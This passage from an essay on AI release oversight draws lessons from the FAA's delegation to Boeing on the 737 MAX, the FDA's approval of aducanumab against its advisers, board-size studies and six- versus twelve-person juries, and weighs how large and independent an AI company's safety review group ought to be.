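The unit's size did not ensure that the FAA heard about dangers, and some of the failures to report them broke no rule. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by itself, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew of this had told the agency. Another representative raised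 concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA.

The earlier calculation about insiders exposing a bad approval should therefore count only the people who know the damaging fact. If each has a 5% chance of speaking up, at least one of 1,500 would almost certainly do so, but with four people the chance is only 19%.

The FAA also came under pressure. The House Committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Some FAA staff told government auditors that their managers had seemed to agree with them in internal meetings, then sided with Boeing after talking to the company, according to NPR's *Watchdog Faults FAA For ‘Significant Misunderstanding’ Of Flight System* (2021). DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation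 Processes* concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the staff acting for the FAA were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. But in 2024 another audit found that the agency's efforts to deal with Boeing's production problems and allegations of undue pressure were "not effective" (AIN's *DOT IG* (2024)).

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the survey measured whether people felt pressure, not whether they gave in to it. Delegation is also sensible in that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than a small government office can. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate work too, but they provided a check that Boeing's employees could not. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. At that point, a few regulators who could act separately were more useful than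 hundreds of extra reviewers on Boeing's payroll.

An AI company often has no outside licensing body, and its reviewers may have no duty to anyone but their employer. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX within days, but nobody can recall a model after its files have leaked. A company could still improve on Boeing's arrangement by requiring its reviewers to report every serious safety concern to an outside assessor, even if nobody has broken a rule.

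### Eleven advisers and one Alzheimer's drug

In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a panel of outside experts about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug developed by Biogen. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing, then analysed more data and argued that one of them, called EMERGE, had succeeded. GlobeNewswire's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* give the panel's votes:

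| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021, reasoning that it would probably help patients because it clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in their brains. Citeline's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question* reported that the agency had expressly ruled out this basis for approval at the panel's meeting, so the advisers had not voted on it. Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days (Buntz (2021), in *Three members of FDA advisory committee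 resign after aducanumab approval*). Knopman, who had not voted because he had worked on the trials, called the process a sham, according to Newser's *FDA Advisers Quit Over Alzheimer's Drug*.

Doubling the panel from 11 advisers to 22 would probably not have changed the result, because the panel could only advise. It was already nearly unanimous, independent of Biogen and well informed. The resignations did not reverse the approval, and they did the FDA less harm than they might have. The first two members to leave were due to step down the following January anyway, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*.

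The FDA's statisticians had been critical of the evidence, while its clinical reviewers had been enthusiastic (Alzforum, *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*). Some panel members complained about how the FDA had framed its questions, and found it hard to tell the agency's views from Biogen's in the briefing document (Oakes (2020), *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*). An AI company's leaders could steer a review in the same way, by choosing the question and mixing the developers' opinions with the evaluators' findings. Reviewers could resist this by setting their own questions and voting again if the grounds for release change.

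Aducanumab was an unusual case. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against its advisory committees about a fifth of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that when it did, it was usually stricter than they had advised. The agency also had an argument for approval, since patients with a fatal disease had few options and Biogen still had to run another trial. But Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had the power to refuse, which the advisers lacked, and in 2022 it limited payment for the drug mostly to patients in trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, citing business reasons.

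Relying on a group that can only advise is riskier for an AI company than for the FDA. The FDA does not earn money from selling a drug, while the chief executive who overrules an AI company's advisers may gain a great deal from the release. Patients can also refuse a doubtful drug, but people harmed by an AI model may never have had a choice.

### Larger boards and company performance

The largest body of statistics on group size concerns company boards. In *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), Yermack studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with larger boards tended to have a lower Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The threat of dismissal also gave chief executives stronger incentives when boards were small. In a working paper on 792 companies, *The Superior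 Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, Yermack found that value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled off. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, with four or five members, is within that four-to-ten range.

Studies in several other countries found a similar pattern, but some studies found no link, and those of Australian companies and American banks found a positive link. These results are hard to interpret mainly because companies choose the size of their boards. If struggling companies add directors to get help, large boards will look harmful even if they do some good.

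Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, partly avoided this problem by using a German law that requires at least 12 people on the supervisory board of a company with up to 10,000 employees, and 16 if the company has slightly more. Companies just above and just below this threshold should otherwise be much alike. Those above it had a return on assets two to three percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q about 0.20 lower. When the law took effect in 1976, companies that had to have larger boards also did worse than similar companies that did not.

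This is probably the best evidence that adding members can make an oversight body less effective. However, the main comparison included only 67 companies, and some may have deliberately stayed below the threshold, although Jenter and colleagues found no sign of this. They also found no evidence that larger boards replaced chief executives less often or paid them more. The larger boards seem to have been worse at controlling costs and judging acquisitions, but these estimates were imprecise.

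A German supervisory board resembles OpenAI's committee in some ways, because it oversees the executives, can inspect company documents and can insist on approving certain transactions. But these studies measured profits and market value, which leave out damage borne by people outside the company. By those measures, a company that released a profitable but dangerous model would look better governed than one whose safety committee cancelled it, even though cancelling it would be better for the public.

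*Board Size and the Variability of Corporate Performance* (Cheng, 2008) bears more directly on safety. Cheng found that companies with larger boards had steadier share prices and profits, spent less on research and development, and made fewer acquisitions. Cheng's explanation is that a larger board has to compromise more to reach agreement, so its decisions are less extreme. Companies in stable businesses may also prefer large boards, which would produce part of this pattern.

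If the explanation is right, a larger review group is less likely to release a very risky model without safeguards. But it may also be less likely to cancel one outright, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A large group might settle for a smaller launch and a few more filters. That is a good result if the risk is moderate, but a bad one if the model should not be released at all.

### Juries of six and twelve

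American courts allow a more direct comparison of group sizes. In 1970 the US Supreme Court allowed states to use six jurors instead of twelve in criminal trials, and researchers began to compare the two. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies covering about 2,000 juries and 15,000 jurors. Twelve-person juries were more likely than smaller ones to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to agree more often. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately.

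These results mostly favour a larger review group. A hung jury does not convict, much as a single veto stops a release. Adding jurors who could refuse led to more refusals, despite the theory that jurors in large groups talk themselves out of objecting. Larger juries also deliberated longer and may have had better recall, which suggests that any loss of individual effort was not serious.

The Supreme Court reasoned that the proportion of jurors on each side matters more than the number, so one holdout among six is in much the same position as two among twelve. Asch's conformity experiments suggest otherwise, because people resisted a majority much better when they had an ally. If each juror independently has a 10% chance of doubting the majority's view, a jury of six has a 47% chance of including at least one doubter and an 11% chance of including at least two. For a jury of twelve, the chances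 are 72% and 34%, so doubling the jury's size roughly triples the chance of having at least two doubters who could support each other.

Many of the studies used mock juries, whose members knew that nobody would go to prison. Some studies of real civil trials had the same problem as the studies of boards, because lawyers could choose the jury's size and tended to ask for twelve jurors in bigger cases. The studies also don't show which size is harder to corrupt, since that depends on what the corrupter wants. One bribed juror can prevent a conviction, but a conviction requires every juror's vote. Similarly, if every reviewer at an AI company has a veto, adding reviewers makes it harder for an executive to force a release through but easier for a competitor to block one.

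Juries also have protections that AI reviewers usually lack. Courts draw jurors from the public, let both sides present evidence and send the jurors home after the verdict, so jurors' careers don't depend on the prosecutor. An AI company could copy part of this by drawing some reviewers by lot from a pool of qualified outsiders shortly before each review. An executive would then have little time to find out whom to pressure, and could do little for those reviewers' careers in return for approval.
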